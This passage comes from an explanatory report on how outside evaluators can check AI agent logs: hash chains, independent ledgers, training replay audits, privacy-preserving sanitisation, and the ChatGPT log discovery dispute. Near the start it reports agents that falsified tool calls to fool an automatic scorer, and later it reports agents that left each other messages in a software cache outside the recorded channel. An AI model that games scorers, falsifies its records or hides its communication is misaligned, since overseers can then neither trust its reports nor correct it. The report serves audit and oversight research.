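It is less clear whether California's rule on deception covers the attack on Hugging Face. The rule applies only outside tests designed to elicit deception, and only if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents falsified tool calls in their own transcripts during a test of hacking, not deception. But METR found that their stated aim was to fool an automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer. Even if the rule applied, the required report could be a page long. It would alert the state to the incident, but METR needed 1,300 transcripts, the message board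 and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to work out what had happened.

Logs that satisfied Article 12 might not have been enough either. For most systems, the article sets out what logs should make possible, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could plausibly comply without keeping a model's reasoning. The agents' messages were in the cache of a software-installation service, and a company might not regard that cache as part of the AI system's log. Article 73 would help preserve evidence, because providers must inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

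The Code of Practice comes closest to covering what METR could not examine, because a proper root-cause analysis would have to consider how OpenAI trained HPIM. But OpenAI would write that analysis itself and send it to regulators, so an independent evaluator would still need permission to see it and the records it is based on.

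## Whether a log can be checked by someone who was not there

Laws on logging leave companies to write their own logs, so an evaluator who arrives months later has to decide how far to trust those logs. The problem predates today's AI agents. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called on standards bodies to develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI, as part of a wider effort to let outsiders verify developers' claims.

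A log can have or lack four separate properties. The shop's record of its wrongful $180 refund could fail on each of them:

| Property | How the refund record could lack it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged since writing | Someone later changes $180 to $18 |
| Complete | The harness never writes down that the order lookup timed out |
| True | The record states that the assistant checked the order, but it did not |
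| Written by more than one party | The shop's own harness wrote every line |

A second writer gives an evaluator something to check a record against, but does not guarantee that the record is complete or true. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the distinction between completeness and truth from financial auditing, where auditors test whether the recorded events happened (occurrence) separately from whether the books contain every event (completeness).

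### How hash chains and signatures work

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that changing one of them breaks the links that follow. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a number and stores the hash of the entry before it. The software computes the hash of entry i as

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ x_i)

where x_i is the content of the entry, H is a standard hash function called SHA-256, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end.

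Suppose entry 7 in the shop's log is the timeout, entry 8 the refund and entry 9 the reply to the customer. If someone changes the refund from $180 to $18, the hash of entry 8 will no longer match the one stored with it or the copy in entry 9. A checker who recomputes the chain from the start will find the first break at entry 8. If someone deletes entry 7, the entry numbers will jump from 6 to 8.

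A person with full control of the log could alter an entry and recompute every hash from there onwards. A digital signature limits who can do this. The signer uses a private key to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it was made with that private key. Signing the latest hash covers the whole log, because that hash depends on every earlier entry. But the shop holds its own private key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again.

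To rule that out, the shop has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a public timestamping service. If it does this every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without contradicting the outsider's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that even an append-only log (one that allows additions but no changes) still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs it.

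These methods protect only what reaches the log. If the harness never records a timeout, the entries are still numbered without a gap, and every hash and signature verifies. If it writes "order checked" when no check took place, the chain preserves the false entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that combines a hash chain with external copies on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recording programs that number every model call, tool call and message between agents, so that an omission leaves a visible gap. This design still relies on the assumption that nothing important happens on a channel without a recorder.

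### Records that only the harness writes

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by the harness itself. They added a chain to the records of aider, an open-source coding harness, and modified aider to misreport its runs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model had never made, that every test passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. This was predictable, since a chain computed over false text is still valid, but it matters because vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails.

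The researchers also audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself, and in one case also produced a checksum for it. The other thirteen had no such log.

A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found that no framework passed. Two people checked a sample of the audit's other findings and agreed with 26 of 33. This was just under the 80% minimum the researchers had set, so they drew no conclusions from those findings. For the main finding, people rechecked only the one verdict on which the two models disagreed, and they agreed with the first model.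 The audit covers only what the software keeps as shipped, and a company that uses one of these frameworks could run its own outside log. Products without public source code, such as Claude Code, were not eligible.

Records can be incomplete even if nobody means to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the prompt. In 28 runs of the unmodified software with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the runs had at least one gap. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and two remain unexplained.

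Because the rejected calls did not run, omitting them hides no file changes, but it does hide what the model tried to do, which a safety evaluator often wants to know. If the shop's harness worked the same way and the model requested three refunds at once, the record would contain only the request that followed. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from the study's five harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader has no way to tell which records are misleading.

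### What readers can tell from a record alone

Dai and colleagues tested how much a careful reader could detect by having five harnesses run fourteen coding tasks twice each. They gave three models the 140 records, the failing test's output from before each run, and the final changes to the code. The models named the fault in 91% (Claude Sonnet 5), 81% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 74% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. When given only the final code, no model named it in more than 17%. A harness's own record is therefore very useful for diagnosing a failure, if it is accurate.

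The models were much worse at judging whether a record was accurate. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or adding an entry, and showed readers the altered and original versions separately. Twenty human volunteers also took part. Three of them judged each version, and the majority view counted as the human answer.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
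|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the sound records. Sonnet 5 had the most usable result, though even that would be of little help if alterations were rare. If 100 of 10,000 records were altered, Sonnet 5 would, at these rates, flag about 49 of them along with about 520 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The alterations tested were careful, and readers would presumably do better with clumsy ones.

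The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. They labelled 87% to 96% of the passages they cited this way, but a mechanical check found that only 41% to 69% qualified, even counting tool output that the harness itself had filed.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked Sonnet 5 directly whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones, too small a difference to mean much. It rejected all 14 records with the invented statement about tests. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that statement as the agent's own report every time.

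Stronger models are now available and may notice more inconsistencies, but a good record with one entry missing may contain none. Zhao gives a short proof that if two different histories would leave the same record, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, no sound method that uses only that record can decide the claim.

### Comparing a record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues check the harness's record of a run against a ledger, a second record that the harness cannot write to. One program sits between the harness and the model and saves every request and reply. Another logs each process the agent starts and each file it changes. A script then checks each record against the other.

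Suppose the company that hosts the shop's model keeps a ledger of everything that passes between the shop's harness and the model. For the conversation about the headphones, the two accounts might look like this:

| Event | Host's ledger | Shop's record |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests the customer's order | Present | Present |
| Harness sends the model a timeout error | Present | Missing |
| Model writes "Order checked: headphones faulty" | Missing | Present |
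| Model requests a refund of $180 | Present | Present |
| Model tells the customer that the refund is on its way | Present | Present |

The ledger and the shop's record each have four entries, so counting them would not reveal a problem. The record is also plausible, since a refund for faulty headphones follows the shop's policy. The evaluator first looks for each ledger entry in the record. The timeout is missing from the record, so it is an omission. The evaluator then looks for each record entry in the ledger. The statement that the headphones were faulty does not appear in the ledger, so it is a fabrication. Either search alone would have found only one of the two problems. If the shop had changed the refund to $18, both searches would have found a mismatch.

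The strongest test of this method used 84 runs with GPT-5.5 in three harnesses, with all matching rules fixed before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewritten entries and 29 of 30 omissions. The search for unsupported entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, though with a sample of that size the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. In a later test of two more harnesses under the same rules, the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms among 56 unaltered records.

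In an earlier test on records from runs of a DeepSeek model, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because a harness records the last tool output of a run but does not send it back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic does not contain it. After the researchers added exemptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained. Anyone who adopts the method will probably need to make similar adjustments for each new record format.

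The researchers also gave a model the matching rules and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. The model succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. A one-line repair, written after the first 50 attempts, stopped all of the second 50, but it also raised two false alarms among 21 unaltered records from one harness.

Giving a reader the ledger was no substitute for the mechanical comparison. In the main set of runs, giving the models the ledger as well as the record changed how often they named the fault by about two percentage points or less. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped the models spot alterations.

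### Where an outside ledger falls short

The results assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. If the shop ran both the harness and the ledger, it could alter both. Dai and colleagues checked their own ledger against copies stored by the provider of GPT-5.5, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The researchers retrieved the copies for the main test within 24 hours. An evaluator who arrives after the provider's retention period may find nothing to compare.

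When a developer tests its own model on its own servers, the provider's copy of the log is no longer independent. The best independent record may then come from whoever received the agent's action. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, the police had their own record of it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes making such records routine. The service that receives an agent's request would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner could then check what the agent did without trusting the company that runs the agent, but only for services that agree to issue receipts.

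Zhao would accept a second writer inside the same company, provided the team that runs the agent does not control that writer. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification but contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record identifies the sender. A gateway run by the firm's IT department is a good check on a faulty harness or a careless team, but it does little to stop a firm that wants to mislead its auditor.

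A ledger also misses any action that bypasses its recording points. Suppose the firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends. If the log of approvals is complete, a single email without an approval refutes the claim. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that every email was recorded, for instance because all email has to pass through the gateway. Zhao therefore recommends naming a second writer for each type of consequential action and routinely comparing the two accounts.

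Two accounts can also agree on something false. In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to tell the model that a failing test had passed and to write the same thing in its record. The part of the ledger that logged model traffic then contained the falsehood too. The other part had logged the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. This exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. Similarly, the host's ledger can prove that the shop's assistant requested a refund, but proving that money moved requires the payment company's records.

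Overhead is a smaller obstacle. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. The program that logged model traffic added about a millisecond to each call. The core software is about 230 lines long, with another 15 to 26 lines of matching rules for each record format. A second party also now holds a copy of customers' conversations, which creates a privacy risk that is harder to measure. Zhao suggests that the second party keep only the fields needed to settle the claim.

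The evidence comes from fourteen coding tasks that one research team ran, each lasting at most seven minutes. The OpenAI runs that METR investigated were far larger. Matching entries is mechanical and should scale to longer runs, but nobody has yet shown that false alarms stay this rare over days of work, or that the recording points cover everything that matters when many agents share an environment.

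### Replaying training steps and signing agents' messages

An evaluator can sometimes test whether a record is true by redoing the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, apply this idea to outsourced fine-tuning, in which a client pays a provider to train a model further and wants to know whether the provider followed the agreed procedure. The audit has four steps:

1. During training, the provider hashes a record of every step and regularly saves the complete state of the training run.
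2. When training ends, the provider seals the records, so that any later change would show.
3. Only then does the auditor choose which steps to check, partly at random.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor restores the last saved state before it, repeats the computation and compares the results bit by bit.

In a demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter model, the provider's record for step 35 of 100 gave the size of the weight change as zero. The auditor's software recomputed it as about 0.085 and rejected the record. The record's seal was intact, and Xia and colleagues state that sealing a report does not make it truthful.

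The chance of finding a problem depends on how many steps the auditor checks. If k of N steps are bad and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5% for one bad step and 41% for ten. An auditor who wanted a 90% chance of picking one of five bad steps would have to check 74.

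Concentrating on steps with unusual reported values cut the 74 checks to 19 when the provider had used the wrong learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights), but raised them to 92 in two of three runs when the provider had skipped updates. These figures also rely on knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not know. For the provider, making training exactly repeatable and recording it added 13% to 50% to the running time of the 7-billion-parameter model.

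Auditors can check training by replaying it because they can have all the inputs. In deployment, an evaluator could not recompute outside events, such as what a customer wrote to the shop or whether the order database was responding at 13:40.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) covers groups of agents, where the usual dispute is over which agent caused a failure. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, a recorder publishes a single hash covering the messages. If a planning agent's instruction disappears but another agent's message cites it, the citation reveals the gap. The system estimates each agent's responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, by rerunning the incident with particular messages removed.

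In simulated accidents, forged entries in an unsigned log shifted blame to an innocent agent in all 450 trials. When the log was signed, the forgeries failed verification and did not change the result. Deleting messages made the estimates less precise, but the system flagged every deletion, and the range it reported always included the true value.

The three approaches leave different things on trust:

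| Approach | What it can establish | What an evaluator still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ledger (Dai and colleagues) | What a record leaves out, adds or changes at the recorded points | The ledger's keeper is honest; nothing important bypassed the recorded points |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | Whether the chosen training steps match their records | The unchecked steps were sound; the auditor's hardware and software match the provider's; the auditor and provider are not colluding |
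| Audita (Du and Chen) | Who sent each message, and which cited messages are missing | Nobody has stolen a key; agents influence each other only through the recorded channel; exact results need components that can be rerun exactly |

Audita's assumption about the recorded channel is the one most likely to fail in practice, given that OpenAI's agents used a software cache to leave each other messages. Du and Chen measured the effect by moving 31% of the coordination between simulated agents off the record. This hid 0.157 of the responsibility on their scale, but it never caused the system to assign an agent too much responsibility. Audita's signatures are also less informative if one company runs all the agents and holds all their keys, because that company could sign anything until the log is sealed.

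## Removing personal and secret information from logs

Conversation logs contain names, health details and passwords, so a company will usually sanitise them before an outside evaluator sees them. Sanitising means changing or removing parts of a log so that it reveals less about people or secrets. This conflicts with using hashes to detect tampering. If the company deletes a customer's name from an entry, the entry no longer matches its recorded hash, and an evaluator can't tell from the hash whether the company deleted anything else.

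A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or account number, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an employer, an age or a rare illness, only narrows down who someone could be, but a few of them together may identify one person. A secret, such as a password or an access key, is harmful to reveal even if it identifies no one.

Pseudonymised data have codes in place of direct identifiers, but someone could still link the records to people, for instance with a table that matches codes to names. Data are anonymous if nobody could identify the people by any means reasonably likely to be used. EU data-protection law does not cover anonymous data, but a company that holds the matching table must still treat pseudonymised data as personal. "De-identified" can describe either kind of data.

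### One log entry, sanitised five ways

Suppose a business customer asks the shop's assistant for a refund and pastes in some details from the script her firm uses to place orders. The log entry contains:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 13:42 |
| Name | Marta Lindqvist |
| Message | She buys headsets for Harrow Pine Architects and needs the refund before her treatment for Erdheim–Chester disease, a very rare blood cancer |
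| File path | /home/mlindqvist/harrowpine/returns.py |
| Access key | hp-live-7Q2xV9 |
| Tool results | Order lookup timed out at 13:42:05; refund of $180 issued at 13:42:09 |

The shop could sanitise the entry in any of these ways, or combine several:

| Method | What the entry becomes | What it protects | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "[Removed] buys headsets for [removed]", with the illness, path and key also blanked out | Every detail that the software finds | Whether two entries concern the same customer, firm or key |
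| Consistent pseudonyms | Customer 4821 buys for Company 77; the same codes appear in the path and in all their other entries | Names, from anyone without the matching table | The means to check the entry against outside records, such as the bank's |
| Generalisation | A customer of a small firm, with a serious illness, asked for a refund on the afternoon of 9 March | Unusual details and combinations | Exact values, including whether the timeout came before the refund |
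| Rewriting by a model | "A business customer asked urgently for a refund for medical reasons. The lookup failed and the assistant paid." | Distinctive wording, and whatever the model leaves out | The customer's words, and certainty that the summary is accurate |
| Synthetic replacement | Jonas Weber, who does not exist, wants a refund before a knee operation | Real customers, if the generator has not copied their details | Evidence that any particular event took place |

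Redaction and pseudonyms both depend on software that finds sensitive text, usually by matching patterns or using a model trained to recognise names. Such software would probably catch "Marta Lindqvist" but could easily miss "mlindqvist" in the file path. Pseudonyms also leave the rare illness in place, and anyone who recognises the customer from it can then read all her other entries, because they carry the same code.

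The shop should remove the access key whichever method it uses for the rest of the entry, because no auditor needs the key's value. Replacing it with a label such as "Key 12" still lets auditors see whether the same key appears elsewhere. The shop should also tell the customer to cancel the key, since other copies may exist.

Consistent pseudonyms are often worth the extra risk because they preserve links between records. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) examined a test of AI-written reports on 30 chest X-ray studies. The records gave each patient an alias, and the aliases showed that the studies came from only 28 patients, so they were not 30 independent cases. Full redaction would have hidden this. In the shop's log, an auditor could use links between entries to check whether 30 wrongful refunds went to 30 customers or to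 one who had found a trick.

Removing text from a log can also mislead its reader. Oin (2026), in *LogDx-CI*, had language models diagnose 35 software failures from logs shortened in various ways. When one tool cut the logs to about 810 tokens on average, the models gave confidently wrong diagnoses in 13% of cases, compared with none when they had the full logs. The tool was built to shorten logs, but redaction to protect privacy can also remove the decisive line. If the shop's software mistook the time of the timeout for part of a phone number and removed it, the assistant would appear to have skipped the order check for no reason.

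### k-anonymity and differential privacy

A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it applies to at least k people. With k = 10, the shop would have to generalise "Erdheim–Chester disease at a small architecture firm" until at least nine other customers fitted the same description, perhaps to "serious illness at a small business". The rule is easy to understand and to check in a table with fixed columns, but much harder to apply to conversations, where any phrase could be an indirect identifier. It also fails to protect people if everyone in their group shares the sensitive fact. If all ten customers from small firms in one town were asking about refunds for medical reasons, anyone who knew that a neighbour was among them would learn that the neighbour was ill.

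Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. Let D be the shop's log, D′ the same log without one customer's data, and M a procedure that adds some randomness before publishing a result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, including one customer's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε give more protection. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is about 148.

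The usual way to publish a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If one user can change the count by at most Δ, the noise has a standard deviation of

√2 · Δ / ε

For an incident count with ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if each user can add at most one incident (Δ = 1) and about 14 if each can add ten (Δ = 10). If the shop's true count is 30 and Δ is 1, the published figure will be within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time. That error is small compared with the chance variation in a count of 30, which has a standard deviation of about 5.5. If Δ is 10, the 95% range widens to between 0 and 60. The shop could keep Δ at 1 by counting affected customers instead of incidents, but a customer with ten wrongful refunds would then count only once.

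Every further publication weakens the guarantee. If the same customer could add an incident to each of 52 weekly counts, and each count has ε = 1, the guarantee for the whole year weakens to ε = 52. The guarantee covers only what the shop publishes, so it does not protect the original log from the shop's staff or from a thief.

### How much sanitised text still reveals

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can write a complete rule for what to remove from free text, because whether a detail is private depends on the context. It concludes that sanitising can reduce the risk by some unknown amount but cannot guarantee privacy.

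In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much personal information sanitised text still reveals. They sanitised patient profiles from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They then simulated someone who knew three facts about a person, worded differently from the original record, and used those facts to search for that person's sanitised record. A language model judged how much of the original record the match revealed. For the patient profiles, the researchers also measured how well a model could answer the exam question from the sanitised version.

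| Method | Information still exposed, patient profiles | Information still exposed, conversations | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal information | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o removes details, then paraphrases | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| A model finds personal details and makes them vaguer | 45% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o guesses personal traits, then removes the clues, three times over | 47% | 54% | 62% |
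| Synthetic text | 48% | 17% | 61% |
| Synthetic text with differential privacy, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 12% | 42% |

The 74% is the share of information exposed, not the share of people identified. It is best compared with the 85% for untouched text, since the search and judging were imperfect even then, so the Azure tool reduced exposure by only 11 points. The tool is designed to remove names, addresses and dates, but most of what a medical profile reveals is in the symptoms, habits and test results. After the tool had processed the text, the search still found the right record for 79% of the patient profiles, down from 92%, and 82% of the conversations, down from 97%.

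With differential privacy, exposure was low, but the text was nearly useless. A model that saw no patient profile answered 44% of the exam questions, slightly more than one that read the differentially private version. One generated profile described a patient with no abnormalities and then listed several. Exposure was probably low because the noise had ruined the text, not because of the formal guarantee, which is too weak at an ε of 1,024 to offer any practical protection. The text was generated with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a modern model might preserve more of the meaning.

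Xin and colleagues assume in their experiment that the attacker knows something about the person and that the person is in the data. A stranger who read one sanitised conversation would learn less, but co-workers, relatives and former partners often know three facts about someone. Xin and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could find.

### Publishing patterns instead of conversations

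An evaluator who wants to know what people use an assistant for may not need to read any conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in the use of Claude, and which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four main steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
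3. Another model writes a title and a description for each group, again without private details.
4. A model acting as a privacy auditor rates each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system deletes those that contain private information.

Most analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group. To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. An evaluator looking for misuse should therefore expect a higher error rate than the 6% in the first test. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

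The researchers ran the auditor on 5,000 real conversations at different stages. It rated about 10% of the raw conversations as containing private information, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The auditor was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. The researchers made the private examples by inserting invented details into clean descriptions.

Clio could give the shop's evaluator a good estimate of how many customers ask about opened goods, but it would be a poor way to find rare failures. If the shop's 30 wrongful refunds were spread over several topics, or formed a group below the minimum size, they would not appear in the results.

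Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, built by Google researchers, that tries to provide one. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the group sizes. It then takes a sample of conversations from each group, and a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the group's description from the top keywords, without seeing any conversation.

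The guarantee greatly reduced the level of detail. The researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio that they had built themselves, and measured what share of the copy's topics Urania also found:

| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Weakest privacy tested | 17 | 72% |
| Strongest privacy tested | 5 | 8% |

Each total is the sum of the ε values for the noisy steps, including the choice of keywords. At the strongest setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the weakest setting, some conversations lost their meaning. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania described the group containing that conversation as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

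Language models that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference does not mean much. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice the lost detail more.

Liu and colleagues also tested privacy by checking whether a detector could tell from the output if one sensitive conversation was among 100. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is pure guessing. With 200 runs, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, and they acknowledge that their attack was simple. They used an ε of 21 for this test, which allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.3 billion, so Urania's score is weak evidence about the formal guarantee. That guarantee also covers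 single conversations, so a user with ten conversations in the data has weaker protection, with an ε ten times as large.

Google now uses Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to requests for AI images, and states that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. This claim is slightly stronger than the guarantee of differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one conversation. A confidential project name that hundreds of employees mentioned could still appear.

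*SHIP* (2026) compares several differentially private methods and notes that earlier work mostly counts each attribute separately. From those counts, an auditor could learn how many conversations had a timeout and how many had a refund, but not how many refunds followed a timeout.

### An attack on Clio's safeguards

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could make a system like Clio reveal one user's illness. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations, adding an invented medical conversation for each of 100 targets, one at a time. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and could read the published descriptions. A language model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of targets.

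The attack succeeded for 39% of targets when the copy of Clio used Claude models and for 81% when it used Qwen models. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when a description revealed the disease. The attacker answered for 17 targets with Claude, all correctly, and for 65 with Qwen, all but one correctly.

The attack worked less often on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the cautious attacker gave an answer for only two of the 100 targets, even though it now knew five symptoms. Both answers were correct. Real Clio runs can cover a million conversations or more, so the risk to an average user is probably very small. Annamalai and colleagues reply that exposing even a handful of people is a serious breach, which is reasonable if those people were deliberately targeted.

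The most troubling result is that the privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had confidently extracted the disease. It gave more than half of them the top rating of 5. A stronger model did no better. The auditor's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information. This helps explain how the same kind of auditor could score 98% in Anthropic's test, which included details such as names, addresses and bank information. It may be good at recognising direct identifiers but poor at noticing that several indirect ones fit a single person.

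Urania resisted the attack better. With ε = 25, the cautious attacker's answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. With ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. (Kairouz is also one of Urania's designers, though the comparison agrees with what the mathematics would predict.)

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In 2026, it let three outside institutions run their own studies through the system, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, and commissioned an additional privacy audit of the data it shared with them. The auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone who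 knows one, could add conversations to the data. The findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the adversary.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, arguing that they had built their AI systems from its articles without permission. A federal court in Manhattan is now handling the case together with related suits, 16 in all, according to the National Law Review (2026). The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether and how often it reproduced their work. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations.

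| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations |
| 2 December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds Wang's orders |
| 15 January 2026 | Wang tells OpenAI to redo its redactions with a lighter touch |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs |
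| 9 July 2026 | The newspapers ask the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence |

In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed the newspapers' content, and that the newspapers conceded this. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' works and hand over only those. This would have exposed far fewer users, but the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI's search and would have had no independent sample for calculating how often copying occurred. METR faced a similar difficulty when it investigated OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the relevant ones.

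Stein rejected the proposal. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections he considered sufficient: the limit of 20 million conversations, de-identification, and a court order restricting use of the material. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang had likewise found in December that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the protective order were inadequate.

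A commentary, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, doubts that removing identifiers can keep such conversations private. The results of Xin and colleagues support that doubt, as does the number of conversations. If a tenth of the 20 million contained private information, as in Anthropic's test of Clio, and redaction failed in 1% of those, 20,000 conversations would still expose someone. But sharing conversations with lawyers bound by a protective order is much less risky than publishing them, so the order may matter more than the redaction.

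OpenAI de-identified the logs itself by redacting the text, and the next dispute was about whether it had removed too much. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, report that Wang called the extent of the redactions "frankly mindboggling". Heavy redaction is a particular problem in a case like this because software that removes every name will also remove reporters' bylines and the names of newspapers, which the plaintiffs need as evidence.

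The March order covered outputs from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang postponed ruling on an earlier request for sanctions.

O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the newspapers alleged in July that OpenAI "chose obstruction" and had misrepresented its ability to search its data. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, saying that retrieving and anonymising logs would be a heavy burden. But an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified in April that the company already had about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had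 used internally to assess infringement. The newspapers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of outputs after the suit began and replacing millions of conversations in the agreed sample.

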